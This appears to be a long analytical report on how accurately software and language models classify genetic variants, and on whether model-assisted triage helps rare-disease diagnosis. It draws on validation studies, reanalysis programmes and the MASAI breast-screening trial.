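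Of the 368 disagreements, 359 have a stated reason. In 167, the software had not applied evidence from patients described in published papers. It had found the right papers for all but one of these variants, but had not extracted the relevant patients. Another 37 concerned laboratory experiments. In 35 others, the software had counted people with the wrong illness, such as a cancer patient with a variant in *CFTR*, the cystic fibrosis gene.

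Only 5,548 of the year's 116,721 variants (4.8%) had a high-confidence ClinVar entry, and Gall and colleagues dropped 17 of those because Natera's own reviewers disagreed with ClinVar. The error rates therefore apply to a small, well-documented minority. These variants should have been easier for the software because it could consult ClinVar too, but they also have more published evidence for it to overlook. For a variant with no literature, an expert would often end at VUS as well, so the software and the expert might agree more often without either being right. The error rate for the variants left out could therefore be higher or lower than 22.7%.

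### Newer tests

Nobody seems to have repeated the Natera study on the same scale with current software. The closest test comes from Providence, an American hospital system that screened patients for variants in 78 genes. *Design and validation of a clinical whole genome sequencing-based assay* (Wagner, Welle and colleagues, 2025) reports how reviewers changed an engine's classifications of 13,096 variants. The engine classified seven variants as pathogenic or likely pathogenic, and reviewers lowered one to VUS. They also raised eight of its 455 VUS to pathogenic, so the engine had identified only six of the 14 variants whose final classification was pathogenic or likely pathogenic.

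One error in seven calls is compatible with a true error rate from below 1% to nearly 60%. Reviewers overturned no benign calls, but they had little opportunity to. They examined a variant only if the engine called it pathogenic or likely pathogenic, or if ClinVar listed it as pathogenic, likely pathogenic or conflicting, or had no interpretation for it. They would have missed a variant wrongly classified as benign by both the engine and ClinVar.

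In a German test with more pathogenic variants, Katzke, Doebel and colleagues (2025, *HerediVar and HerediClassify*) compared their engine's classifications of 2,396 variants in hereditary breast and ovarian cancer with those of an expert committee. The engine classified 77% of the committee's pathogenic variants as pathogenic or likely pathogenic, but only 10% of its likely pathogenic ones. It classified 88% of the likely pathogenic variants as variants of uncertain significance (VUS), mainly because it had no machine-readable data on families and patients.

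The engine made false benign calls on 11 variants, or 0.5% of the whole set. The share among pathogenic variants alone must be higher. In eight of the 11, the engine had found the variant likely benign for its effect on splicing (how a cell assembles a gene's message) and uncertain for its effect on the protein. A rule for combining the two results then discarded the uncertain one. A score that averages over such different errors is not very informative. Katzke and colleagues report F1 scores, which combine missed and false results in one number, on 130 variants. Their engine scored 68%, VarSome 63%, and InterVar, a free rule engine, 62%.

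Bastida-Lertxundi, Martí-Carrera and colleagues ran 24 variants from 20 Spanish patients through commercial programs (*Evaluating seven bioinformatics platforms for tertiary analysis of genomic data*, 2025). Eisenhart, Brickey and colleagues compared their own engine with InterVar on variants that ClinGen's expert panels had classified (*Automating ACMG variant classifications with BIAS-2015 v2.1.1*, 2025).

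| Software and test | Pathogenic variants it did not call pathogenic | Other variants it called pathogenic |
|---|---|---|
| QCI (Gall and colleagues) | 22.7% | 1.7% |
| QCI (Bastida-Lertxundi and colleagues) | 4 of 24 | No such variants in the test |
| Franklin (Bastida-Lertxundi and colleagues) | 2 of 24 | No such variants in the test |
| VarSome (Bastida-Lertxundi and colleagues) | 3 of 24 | No such variants in the test |
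| InterVar (Eisenhart and colleagues) | 35.7% | 9.9% |
| BIAS-2015 (Eisenhart and colleagues) | 26.0% | 11.9% |

Franklin looks best in the Spanish test, but all 24 variants were pathogenic or likely pathogenic, so a program that called everything pathogenic would have had a perfect score. *NMPhenogen* compared another classifier with Franklin on 100 variants and found that Franklin moved more of them into the pathogenic or benign classes. That would leave fewer variants as VUS, but it could also increase false pathogenic or benign calls. The Spanish test did find some false benign calls. VarSome and another program, CentoCloud, both called a chromosome 15 deletion benign, although the hospital had classified it as likely pathogenic.

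InterVar may be the better choice for a laboratory that reviews every variant of uncertain significance (VUS), although BIAS-2015 beats it on most measures and Eisenhart and colleagues present BIAS-2015 as the better tool. Among 1,000 pathogenic and 1,000 benign variants, InterVar would leave about 97 more of the pathogenic ones and 263 more of the benign ones unrecognised than BIAS-2015 would. If these all became VUS, reviewing them at $150 each would cost $54,000. BIAS-2015 would make about 20 more false pathogenic calls, at an invented cost of $600,000. Some of those calls may concern variants that the panels had left uncertain, but InterVar would be cheaper even if only a quarter of the variants were truly harmless. Eisenhart and colleagues also tuned BIAS-2015 on the variants they tested it with, so it probably performs worse on new ones.

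All these engines lack some of the evidence. *Comprehensive evaluation of ACMG/AMP-based variant classification tools* (Ghasemnejad, Liang and colleagues, 2026) lists the criteria that each program automates. InterVar, Franklin and VarSome all omit the criterion for a new variant in a child of unaffected parents, the one that moved the four-year-old girl's variant from VUS to likely pathogenic. The study tested how well programs rank genes in 151 patients, not how well they classify variants. Franklin put the causative gene in the top ten in 62% of cases, compared with 68% for a program built around patients' symptoms.

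### Language models

In the Natera study, the most common fault was that the software found the papers but did not extract the evidence. Language models might fix this. *Large Language Models for Variant-Centric Functional Evidence Mining* (2026) tested two models on reports of laboratory experiments. A model first has to check that a paper is about the right variant, because evidence about a different one is useless. After a successful match, OpenAI's o4-mini judged whether an experiment pointed towards damaging or benign with a specificity of 0.828. If "damaging" was the positive result, the model misread about one in six experiments that pointed towards benign.

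*Precision Grounding* tested how well GPT-4o, o1, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1 summarise what is known about a variant. All four sometimes got the variant's pathogenicity wrong. When GPT-4o used curated databases instead of a web search to summarise 50 variants, the average accuracy score an expert gave its summaries rose from 4.02 to 4.76, and clinically harmful mistakes, such as summarising the wrong variant, disappeared.

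*Un nou sistem bazat pe AI simplifică interpretarea variantelor genetice* (Scarlat, 2026) describes a test in which access to databases also helped. A small open model answered 41% of 100 expert-validated questions correctly on its own and 94% with 44 database tools. Newer and larger models may need less help. But answering a question about a variant is easier than weighing all the evidence on it, and nobody seems to have published a test of a language model on the full guideline with false pathogenic and false benign calls counted separately.

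### Errors made with high confidence

Some false calls come with so much apparent evidence that they would pass a confidence threshold. For example, in a 2026 study in *GeroScience*, researchers at Semmelweis University in Budapest examined the genomes of 20 healthy adults, and automated analysis flagged normal variants as severe damage in every one, according to Infobae.

The fault lay in GRCh38, the current standard reference sequence. About 70% of it comes from one anonymous man, and at some positions it contains a version of a gene that very few people have. At those positions, software that compares a patient with the reference therefore treats the common, healthy version as a change. In the gene *SLC37A4*, the reference has an extra piece of DNA that most people lack, so the software reported missing DNA in all 20 participants. Losing both working copies of this gene causes a severe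 metabolic disease that begins in infancy. The same kind of error in *CIMIP2A* produced false warnings of male infertility.

The third gene, *GPR33*, stopped working in humans thousands of years ago, but the reference genome contains a working version. The software correctly detected the signal that cuts the gene short but wrongly treated it as a severe mutation.

Very strong evidence that a variant destroys a gene, plus one point of supporting evidence, gives a probability of about 0.99 that the variant is pathogenic. This is above the review range in the worked example where the reviewer sometimes errs, so the variant would skip review. But the probability reflects only how losing the gene would affect the patient, and leaves out the chance that the gene is not missing.

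Specialists now catch these errors by looking the variants up in gnomAD, but Gyula Richárd Nagy, one of the researchers, warned that this manual correction could not keep up with mass screening. Software could do the lookup instead, because any automatic frequency test would reject a variant that nearly everybody has. The test could still miss the error if the software describes the artificial gap differently from the database. The software would then find no match and count the variant as absent from the population, which adds evidence of pathogenicity. A laboratory could also block any "severe" variant that turns up in many of its own patients.

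The study was small and all the participants had European ancestry, but the problem is much older and more widespread. *Characterization and identification of hidden rare variants in the human genome* counted 374 rare versions with functional consequences still in the reference genome GRCh38, 68 of them in genes listed in OMIM, a catalogue of inherited disorders. *Genome annotation for clinical genomic diagnostics* cites an analysis of one much-studied genome in which errors in the reference or in gene descriptions explained 44.9% of the variants that seemed to disable a gene.

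A newer reference genome, T2T-CHM13, corrects some faults, such as repeated stretches of DNA that older versions had merged into one. But it may not reduce the work of reviewing variants. In *T2T-CHM13 improves read mapping and detection of clinically relevant genetic variation*, software rated 13% more variants as having a moderate or high impact with T2T-CHM13 than with GRCh38.

A patient's harmful variant can also be missed if it matches a rare version in the reference, because the software then finds no difference and makes no call. The Budapest team describes this as a theoretical risk. Neither a threshold nor a check of the software's calls could reveal the missed variant, because there would be no call to check.

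### What would catch each error

The review range in the worked example covers the whole VUS class, so a laboratory that followed it would send every variant classified as VUS to an expert. The German engine returned about 37% of the nearly 40,000 variants in its database as VUS. At half an hour each, reviewing them would take one analyst more than 7,000 hours, or over four years of work. Confident but wrong classifications fall outside the range and need another safeguard.

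| Error | What would catch it |
|---|---|
| Likely pathogenic variant returned as VUS for lack of family data | A threshold that defers the variant, if the expert can then obtain the data |
| Variant that cuts the *RIT1* protein short, called pathogenic when the evidence supports only a VUS | A hard rule that lowers the weight of such evidence where it doesn't fit the gene |
| *ABCA4* variant with a frequency of about 7% in Europeans, called benign although it causes eye disease alongside a severe second variant | A hard rule, in the form of a list of exceptions |
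| Normal *SLC37A4* gene called damaged | A hard rule that compares every "severe" variant with its frequency |
| *PIEZO1* variant called likely benign in a patient with lymphoedema | A person who knows the patient's symptoms |
| Variant that really belongs to an inactive copy of the gene | A person who looks at the raw reads |

The *RIT1*, *ABCA4* and *PIEZO1* examples come from the Italian laboratory behind *Variant Selection and Interpretation*. Variants in *PIEZO1* can cause a dominant blood disorder or a recessive disease of the lymphatic system. VarSome assessed the patient's variant as if the gene caused only dominant disease, and rated it too common to be harmful because gnomAD contained 13 copies. The recessive disease fitted the patient, and for that disease the laboratory would classify the variant as a VUS. The laboratory discards nearly all variants that are automatically classified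 as benign before anyone sees them, so such an error could go unnoticed.

Some genes have an inactive copy elsewhere in the genome. When software pieces together the short stretches of sequence called reads, it can assign reads from the copy to the working gene. *Quantitative Analysis of Pseudogene-Associated Errors During Germline Variant Calling* searched 13,307 genomes and identified 234 genes with possible copies, 177 of which the reference did not list. Such copies can produce false reports of clinically significant variants. A trained person may recognise the mixture in the reads, but a rule engine that receives only the finished list of variants cannot. Wagner and colleagues had staff inspect the reads for possible pathogenic variants and VUS.

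Sorting the 359 explained disagreements in the Natera study the same way shows roughly how much each remedy could help. About 57% required a proper reading of published patients or experiments. Another 20% required judgement about ambiguous evidence, the wrong illness, or healthy people who carry a harmful variant. Hard rules and better databases might have prevented 18%, mostly those involving variants common in particular populations. Only 6% came from differences over prediction scores and protein regions, where better thresholds would help most directly.

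### How many unreviewed calls to check

A laboratory that stops reviewing some calls can still check a random sample of them. If the true error rate is e, the chance of finding no errors in n independent checks is (1 − e)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit on e is the value that makes this chance 5%, which is close to 3/n. After 600 checks without an error, the limit is about 0.5%. GPT-4o made no harmful mistakes in its 50 database-assisted summaries, but by the same formula its rate of such mistakes could still be almost 6%.

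Whether an error rate of 0.5% is low enough depends on the cost rule. The table shows the highest error rate at which accepting a call costs no more than reviewing it, based on the invented costs given earlier for the two errors.

| Reviewer | Tolerable error, pathogenic calls | Clean checks needed | Tolerable error, benign calls | Clean checks needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never wrong, $150 | 0.5% | 600 | 0.25% | 1,200 |
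| Wrong on 1–2% of variants, $150 | 2.5% | 120 | 1.25% | 240 |
| Wrong on 3% of variants, $40 | 6% | 50 | 1.6% | 190 |

So if the alternative is a reviewer who makes no mistakes, 600 checks that find no errors are just enough for pathogenic calls, but only half the number needed for benign calls. With realistic reviewers, 600 is more than enough for both. At half an hour each, 600 checks take 300 hours and cost about $24,000 including overheads.

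A good system can easily fail such a test. If the true error rate is 0.2%, 600 checks will turn up at least one error about 70% of the time. A single error raises the upper limit to about 0.8%, and the laboratory would then need about 950 checks in total, with no further errors, to lower the limit to 0.5%.

Reviewers make mistakes too, which complicates counting the software's errors. A reviewer who misjudges 3% of variants will dispute about 18 of 600 correct classifications, so the laboratory needs a second opinion or new evidence to settle each dispute. The reviewer should also classify each variant before seeing the software's answer.

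The laboratory should also sample different variants rather than patients, and then weight each error by the number of patients it affects. In the Natera data, only 0.44% of automated negative results were wrong, because most of them concerned common harmless variants. A check of 600 of these results chosen at random would have found two or three errors on average, and none about 7% of the time, although the software was missing 63% of positive results. A check of 600 different variants would have found about 40 errors.

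A low average error rate can also hide a group of calls that are wrong more often. Suppose 950 of 1,000 pathogenic calls are always right and the other 50 are wrong 10% of the time. The overall error rate is 0.5%, but accepting one of those 50 costs $3,000 on average, so an expert should review all 50. A laboratory that suspects such a group, for instance calls in genes with inactive copies, should check it separately.

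Many laboratories make too few pathogenic calls to collect 600 checked ones. The engine at Providence made seven among 13,096 variants, so it would need to process more than a million variants to produce 600. A laboratory with 50 automated pathogenic calls a month could collect 600 in a year, but only by checking every one. By then it will probably have updated the engine or its databases, and clean checks on the old version will be weaker evidence about the new one. At that volume, continuing to review every pathogenic call is simpler.

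## Does model-assisted triage reduce harm to patients?

In triage, a model is meant to pick a few variants out of thousands for experts to examine and decide on, much as Natera's scientists review what the software proposes. Triage could reduce harm by showing an expert a disease-causing variant they would otherwise have missed, or by freeing expert time for variants where a mistake would do the most damage. To demonstrate either benefit, a study has to follow patients beyond the ranked list to their diagnosis, treatment and health. The main published tests mostly stop at the diagnosis.

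| What the researchers measured | Studies with a result |
|---|---|
| Whether the software finds or ranks a known cause | 6 |
| Reviewers' time with and without the software | 1 |
| New diagnoses | 9 |
| False pathogenic calls avoided | 0 |
| Changes in care, compared with usual practice | 0 |
| Health outcomes | 0 |

No published randomised trial seems to have compared patients whose variants a model triaged with patients whose variants staff handled in the usual way.

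### Finding causes that experts already know

De La Vega, Chowdhury and colleagues (2021), in *Artificial intelligence enables comprehensive genome interpretation and nomination of candidate diagnoses*, tested Fabric GEM, a commercial program that ranks genes by how well they match a patient's variants and symptoms. They ran it on 119 diagnosed patients from a children's hospital in San Diego, mostly newborns in intensive care, and 60 from five other centres. GEM ranked the causative gene first or second in over 90% of cases and gave reviewers a median of three genes to consider. In 14 unsolved cases, it produced one new finding. Reviewers rejected its candidates in three of the others, and it found nothing new in the remaining ten.

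Some of those ten patients may have had no genetic cause that sequencing could detect. Experts found an answer in every solved case, so tests on solved cases exaggerate how often a short list is worth reading. Some of the San Diego patients had taken part in a randomised trial, but the trial tested genome and exome sequencing, not the software.

AI-MARRVEL, a free program, ranked the right gene first in twice as many cases as the other methods in its developers' tests, according to Baylor College of Medicine. It also gives a confidence level, which is more useful than a ranking for deciding when to defer to an expert. *The Heart of Transformation*, a review of AI in heart disease, reports that 98% of the program's confident suggestions were right. In the developers' 2024 paper in *NEJM AI*, these suggestions covered 57% of the diagnosable cases in a collection of 871. A laboratory that examined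 only the confident suggestions would therefore have missed more than two in five of the possible diagnoses.

A low rank can hide a diagnosis just as a filter can. *LA-MARRVEL* describes a patient whose disease came from the gene *VARS2*. AI-MARRVEL had ranked *VARS2* 26th, so an analyst who read only the first ten entries would have missed it. The top-ranked gene, *ANO5*, usually causes muscle disease, but this patient had a small head and an underdeveloped cerebellum. A language model that compared the symptoms with each gene's known disorders moved *VARS2* to first place.

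In a community challenge reported by Stenton and colleagues (2024), 16 teams entered 52 models, and the best of them ranked the causative variants in the top five for 13 of 14 solved families. Some entries included manual review. The challenge also led to diagnoses in two unsolved families, after RNA tests confirmed the suggested variants.

A cut-off that works for one group of patients can fail for another. *The impact of damaging epilepsy and cardiac genetic variant burden* used a GEM score of 0.69 as the cut-off for damaging variants in young people who had died suddenly, on the grounds that it had recovered 95% of true positives in critically ill newborns. Sudden death has different causes and a different share of genetic cases, so the recovery rate and the number of false alarms may not be the same in this group.

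### The Boston study of 376 unsolved cases

The most detailed test of a language model for triage is *LLM-Assisted Reanalysis of Unsolved Rare Disease Genomes Increases Diagnostic Yield* (Jaech et al., June 2026). A team from Boston Children's Hospital, Harvard and OpenAI gave 376 cases to o3 Deep Research, an OpenAI model that searches the literature before it answers. Earlier analysis had not produced a diagnosis in any of the cases, and specialists from several disciplines had discussed many of them.

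In OpenAI's *Using AI to help physicians diagnose rare genetic diseases affecting children* (2026), the model received a list of each patient's symptoms in standard terms, a table of the variants left after ordinary filtering, and sometimes a doctor's notes. The table gave each variant's rarity, predicted effect, ClinVar class and signal quality, usually for both parents as well. The model had to propose the most plausible genetic explanation and give its evidence. At least two team members then judged each candidate by the ACMG/AMP criteria and settled disagreements by consensus. A finding counted as a diagnosis only if the variant was pathogenic or likely pathogenic, an approved clinical laboratory confirmed it, and the clinical team gave the family the result.

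| Patients | Cases | Diagnoses | Yield (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurodevelopmental conditions | 100 | 10 | 10.0% (4.9–17.6) |
| Neuromuscular disease | 61 | 4 | 6.6% (1.8–16.0) |
| Sudden unexpected death in childhood | 200 | 2 | 1.0% (0.1–3.6) |
| Early psychosis | 15 | 2 | 13.3% (1.7–40.5) |
| All | 376 | 18 | 4.8% (2.9–7.5) |

According to OpenAI, other clinicians or laboratories had already made seven of the 18 diagnoses, but the records the team reviewed did not include them. The other 11, or 2.9% of the cases, were new. The seven rediscoveries are useful as a check on the model because others had reached the same diagnoses without it.

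Some of the suggestions would have been hard for a rule engine to produce. For a child with psychosis, the model linked a run of poor-quality readings on chromosome 22 to the child's heart and immune problems and suggested that a piece of the chromosome was missing. Genome sequencing confirmed the deletion, which was not in the table of variants.

In several other cases, public databases already listed the variant as pathogenic or likely pathogenic. A much simpler program that checked old cases against new database entries might have found these too. Jaech and colleagues had no comparison group, so their study can't show how many of the 18 diagnoses depended on the model's reasoning. In their abstract, they call for a prospective study at several centres with proper comparators.

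### What the model's confidence was worth

Before turning to the unsolved cases, the team tested the model on solved ones and used the results to improve its instructions, so these results are not an independent test. The model gave the correct answer in both runs for 48 of 51 patients with various rare conditions and for 45 of 57 with neuromuscular disease. In 15 genomes sequenced with a technique that reads longer stretches of DNA, it identified the right gene every time and both disease-causing variants in 12.

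The model also gave each answer a confidence score. The minimum score, presumably the lower of the two runs' scores for each case, averaged 85.6 for consistently correct answers and 42.1 for wrong or unknown ones. OpenAI says the scores were not calibrated probabilities, and the reviewers used them only to decide which candidates looked most promising.

A gap between two average scores isn't enough to set a deferral threshold. Wrong answers would average 42 if 40% of them scored 90 and the rest scored 10, and a cut-off of 85 would then let through 40% of them. A laboratory would need the full spread of scores to know how many errors lie above any cut-off.

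A high score would also be weaker evidence of a right answer in unsolved cases, where right answers are much rarer. Suppose a cut-off accepts 90% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones. If the model is right in 90% of solved cases, nearly 99% of the answers above the cut-off are correct. If the model can find the answer in only 5% of unsolved cases but proposes one in every case, that share falls to 32%. A lower prior probability has the same effect on a variant effect predictor.

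### How much reviewers have to read

The only direct measurement of time saved comes from *Evidence Aggregator* (Twede and Conard, 2025), which describes a Microsoft tool that uses a language model to search papers and compile notes on a gene. When analysts tried it on rare disease cases, their review time fell by 34%, and they got through more papers and variants per hour. The tool found 97% of the relevant papers but extracted details such as inheritance and symptoms with only about 80% accuracy. Analysts would have to check every extracted detail to keep errors out of the classification, which might reduce the time saved.

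Most other studies count candidates instead of hours. The next table lists five of them alongside the Boston study. Microsoft's *Talos* describes an open-source program, built with Australian and American partners, that rechecks stored genomes against new entries in public databases. *Efficient reinterpretation of rare disease cases using Exomiser* applied Exomiser, a widely used program that ranks variants by symptoms, to undiagnosed patients in Britain's 100,000 Genomes Project. *Solving patients with rare diseases through programmatic reanalysis of genome-phenome data* searched European cases for known pathogenic variants. James, Clark and colleagues (2020), in *Partially automated whole-genome sequencing reanalysis of previously undiagnosed pediatric patients*, used software to extract new symptoms from medical records at least a year after the first analysis. *Exploring the strengths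 and limitations of AI-driven variant prioritization versus manual curation* ran AI-MARRVEL and a commercial program, AION, on cases of suspected immune disorders.

| System | Unsolved cases | Candidates for review | Diagnoses |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 Deep Research (Jaech and colleagues) | 376 | Usually two to six per case | 18 (4.8%) |
| Talos | 4,735 | Median of 1.3 per family in earlier tests | 241 (5.1%) |
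| Exomiser | 24,015 | "Extensive manual interpretation" | 463 (2%) |
| European search for known variants | 4,411 | Average of 1.45 per case | 120 (2.7%) |
| James and colleagues | 48 | 90% fewer variants than in manual reanalysis | 2 (4.2%) |
| AI-MARRVEL and AION | 22 | Up to two strong candidates per case | 1 (5%) |

The programs can't be ranked by yield, because their patients differed in how likely they were to have a single-gene disease and in how thoroughly someone had already searched for a genetic cause. But the yields show that a language model isn't necessary for a yield of about 5%. A review of 29 studies, cited in *Reanalysis of genomic data in rare disease*, found an average yield of 10% after about two years. *Re-analysis of whole-exome sequencing data uncovers novel diagnostic variants*, which used another AI-based program, also reported a 10% rise and attributed it to updated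 symptoms and better data processing as well as better interpretation.

The Boston figures allow a rough estimate of the work behind each diagnosis. The range of two to six candidates comes from Alan Beggs, one of the researchers, who said in OpenAI's *How AI Helps Solve Medical Mysteries at Boston Children's Hospital* (2026) that sometimes none of them is right. At that rate, the team examined between 750 and 2,250 candidates, or 42 to 125 per diagnosis. If two reviewers each spent half an hour on every candidate, and each half hour cost the $40 used earlier for wages and overheads, a diagnosis cost between $3,300 and $10,000. Nobody recorded the hours, and the true figure could be well below that because experts can dismiss many candidates in minutes.

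Talos gives experts less to read because its developers accepted that it would miss some diagnoses. In tests on families with known diagnoses, it found 90% of those it was designed to find in a group of critically ill children and 87% in another group. The diagnoses it missed among the critically ill children resulted largely from the developers' choice. Some involved recessive variants without support in ClinVar. Human analysts had classified these by using laboratory experiments or by working out that the child's two variants lay on different copies of the gene. Talos doesn't send such cases for review, although they are where an expert's ability to seek new evidence matters most. According to its documentation, from Population Genomics, Talos also doesn't cover repeated short sequences, variants present in only some of a person's cells, or new disease genes.

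### False calls, care and health

None of these studies measured whether triage prevents false pathogenic calls. Accredited laboratories confirmed that all the variants behind the Talos diagnoses were pathogenic or likely pathogenic. But Talos relies on ClinVar, which laboratories also consult, so a wrong entry could cause the same error in both.

A correct classification can also lead to a wrong diagnosis. AI-MARRVEL and AION marked 14 variants as strong candidates in the patients with suspected immune disorders, and 13 of them met the criteria for pathogenic or likely pathogenic. Experts considered only three clinically relevant, and only one explained a patient's illness. Most of the others were single copies of variants that cause recessive disease. The programs agreed on only one of the 14, the variant that explained the illness.

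One of the three was a *BRCA1* variant in a woman tested for an immune disorder. The finding could lead to cancer surveillance or surgery for her and her relatives. Triage can therefore uncover a serious risk that nobody was looking for, but if the classification is wrong, it can also cause the kind of harm that followed the doubtful *BRCA2* result in the Colorado teacher's family.

Evidence on care comes from individual stories. One of the Boston diagnoses was Kyra's. She first showed muscle weakness at nine, needed a wheelchair and a ventilator by 13, and received the result about a week before she turned 28. OpenAI says the diagnosis brought some closure, but reports no new treatment. Stav Rones, another participant in the Boston centre's research, said knowing his condition helped him plan a family, and Beggs said it put Rones in touch with a company developing a drug.

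In Canada, an algorithm called ThinkRare searches hospital records for children who may need genetic testing. *How AI Is Speeding Up the Diagnostic Odyssey for Rare Diseases* (Spichak, 2026) reports 21 diagnoses so far, including one for a ten-year-old boy whose family could then get support at school they had been unable to get before. These are real benefits, but they are little evidence of how often a diagnosis changes treatment. In the Boston study, 200 of the children had died suddenly, so a diagnosis could help only their relatives.

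Jaech and colleagues did not measure time saved, cost, clinicians' effort, the work caused by false positives, or changes in care. Spichak says the Boston team now plans to study all of these. A randomised trial would be feasible, at least for measuring diagnoses. To have the usual 80% chance of detecting a difference between yields of 5% and 3%, it would need about 1,500 patients in each group, and Talos has already processed more than that. Measuring health outcomes would require far more patients and years of follow-up, because most diagnoses don't lead to a specific treatment.

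### Whether the reviewer is still independent

Safe triage depends on experts rejecting the model's bad suggestions. People often follow a computer's advice even when they have reason to doubt it, a tendency called automation bias. No published study seems to have measured it in variant scientists, so the evidence has to come from other specialties.

The clearest experiment is in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023). 27 radiologists graded mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system, some of which were deliberately wrong. Very experienced radiologists graded 82% of images correctly when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 80% and 20%. These drops are large enough to take seriously, even though the suggestions were wrong far more often than a good system's would be and a wrong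 grade doesn't always change a woman's care.

Spichak describes a recent study by Aranzazu Viñas, a psychologist at the University of the Basque Country, which suggests that doctors keep trusting an AI's judgement after new clinical information shows it is wrong. Viñas expects such errors to be even harder to notice in rare diseases, where the evidence is poor. Variant scientists may do better because their criteria make them justify each piece of evidence, or worse because a language model supplies a fluent argument along with its answer.

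In the earlier cost-rule example, review was more expensive than accepting the automated calls when the reviewer repeated half of the model's mistakes. The experienced radiologists did about as badly as that reviewer. The reviewers in Boston knew the model's confidence when they judged its candidates, and each presumably read the same explanation, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

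The model's influence on reviewers can also help, since they gain from its answer only if they sometimes change their minds after seeing it. Catherine Brownstein, another of the Boston researchers, said that during development the model seemed to get one of 20 solved cases wrong, until the team looked again and found that the patient had a second genetic condition they had missed.

Blind review is difficult in triage, because reviewers can tell from a variant's presence on the list that the model ranked it highly. A laboratory could mix in a few variants that the model had ranked low, without telling reviewers which they were. If reviewers accepted these about as readily as the model's choices, the laboratory would know that its reviewers were trusting the list too much. The check would also sometimes find a disease-causing variant that the model had ranked too low.

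### The nearest trial with patient outcomes

Researchers have gone further in testing deferral in breast screening than in genetics. *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral to clinicians* (Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues, 2023) describes a system called CoDoC, which learns from past cases at which confidence scores an AI is less reliable than clinicians and defers cases with those scores to them. On stored British mammograms, it produced 25% fewer false positives than the usual two readers while missing no more cancers, and cut clinicians' workload by 66%. The study was retrospective and did not affect any patient's care.

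The Swedish MASAI trial randomly assigned more than 100,000 women to AI-supported screening or to standard screening, in which two radiologists read every mammogram. In the AI group, software scored each mammogram for risk. Two radiologists read those with the highest scores, and one read the rest. Radiologists made 44% fewer readings in the AI group and detected 338 cancers, compared with 262 in the standard group.

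Finding more cancers is not always a benefit, since some would never have caused harm. The trial's main outcome was therefore interval cancers, which appear between a negative screen and the next appointment. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues reported in *The Lancet* in 2026 that there were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the standard group. The difference could be due to chance, but the trial set out to show only that AI support was not substantially worse, and it did. Screening found 80.5% of cancers with AI and 73.8% without, at the same rate of false positives. The trial has not shown an effect on deaths.

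At least one radiologist read every mammogram in both groups of the MASAI trial. The trial therefore supports using one reader instead of two when a model rates the risk as low, but it did not test using none. The equivalent in a genetics laboratory would be to use one reviewer instead of two for some variants.

Errors in variant classification are also harder to detect than errors in breast screening. A woman whom radiologists wrongly recall for more tests usually learns within weeks that she doesn't have cancer, and a cancer that they miss often becomes apparent within a year or two. Someone with a false pathogenic *BRCA* result may have surgery without any test ever contradicting the result, and a carrier of a truly pathogenic variant may stay healthy for decades. A trial of variant triage would therefore have to rely on later assays, family studies and follow-up in registries to find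 errors, because it could not simply count them after two years.

A wrong variant classification can affect more people than a misread mammogram, because the patient's relatives and strangers may share the variant. CoDoC learns when to defer to a clinician from many past cases of the same task, but most genes have too few resolved variants for a laboratory to learn where its experts outperform the software.

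### The case for automating more

Without automated classification, many patients would get no classification. Beggs said that about 2,000 of the 5,000 families enrolled at his centre still lack a diagnosis. If reanalysis could solve 5% of their cases, existing knowledge would be enough to give about 100 families an answer. Laboratories still re-examine old cases only ad hoc, according to *Genomics workforce views on automating genomic reanalysis*. *Approach to Cohort-Wide Re-Analysis of Exome Data in 1000 Individuals* attributes this to limited staff and a lack of reimbursement.

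People also miss things that software would not. About 45% of the Talos diagnoses came from improved filtering and analysis, including cases where someone had set the original symptom filter too narrowly. Brownstein said that researchers tire after a few pages of search results, whereas the model had followed one gene to page 30 of the results. The comparisons between laboratories showed that experts also disagree with each other.

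The results from Talos support the part of this argument that concerns the search. Patients received a diagnosis an average of 32 days after the key evidence became public, and preparing 1,000 genomes for analysis cost about $11. VCGS, an Australian clinical laboratory, reports in *Automated reanalysis using Talos* that it now does monthly rechecks of all eligible undiagnosed patients tested since 2019.

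The Talos results don't support removing the expert at the end. After the first pass, Talos flagged about one variant a month for every 200 patients, or some 24 a month for the whole group. At half an hour each, reviewing them takes 12 hours a month and costs less than $1,000. Only about 19 of the 241 diagnoses came from these later rounds. If all the patients had been enrolled throughout the 29 months, reviewers would have examined roughly 35 variants for each diagnosis. Accepting all 35 without review would save about $1,400 in staff time but give up to 34 families a wrong or irrelevant result. One false pathogenic call, at the invented cost of $30,000, would cost about 20 times what was saved.

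Inconsistency among human experts also doesn't show that software would be more accurate, because inconsistent experts might still be wrong less often than a consistent program. None of the studies compared unreviewed software with experts and then used later evidence to check which was right.

### The case for deferring more

Those who want experts to see far more variants can point to errors that no confidence score reveals, such as healthy genes that looked damaged because of the reference genome. They can also argue that half an hour of an analyst's time is a small burden compared with an unnecessary operation. Experts reviewed every new diagnosis in the Boston study and the Talos programme, and they discarded most of the models' candidates. On this evidence, an expert should examine any variant that a model selects as a candidate diagnosis.

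Sending experts everything that a model is unsure about is harder to defend. De La Vega and colleagues estimate that fully reviewing the roughly 100 variants left in an average case would take 50 to 100 hours, and say that in practice analysts review about ten. A policy of reviewing all 100 would therefore leave about 90 unreviewed.

Even short lists of candidate variants can take a lot of expert time to review. If a model proposed two to six candidates for each of the 2,000 undiagnosed families in Boston, two reviewers each spending half an hour per candidate would need between 4,000 and 12,000 hours in total, or roughly two and a half to seven and a half years of one person's working time. They might find 100 diagnoses. The European project also had to recruit expert centres to share the work. *Genomic reanalysis of a pan-European rare-disease resource yields new diagnoses* (2025) describes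 37 centres sharing two levels of review for 6,447 people.

Screening more old cases doesn't guarantee answers at the same rate either. A semi-automated programme at Boston Children's Hospital, run by Rockowitz and colleagues, found candidate variants in 2% of the cases it reviewed, and still had to pay for confirming the results and contacting the families, according to Base by Base's *Episode 314*, a podcast summary. If a laboratory defers more variants to experts but has no staff for that work, the diagnoses the software would have missed will wait in the experts' backlog instead.
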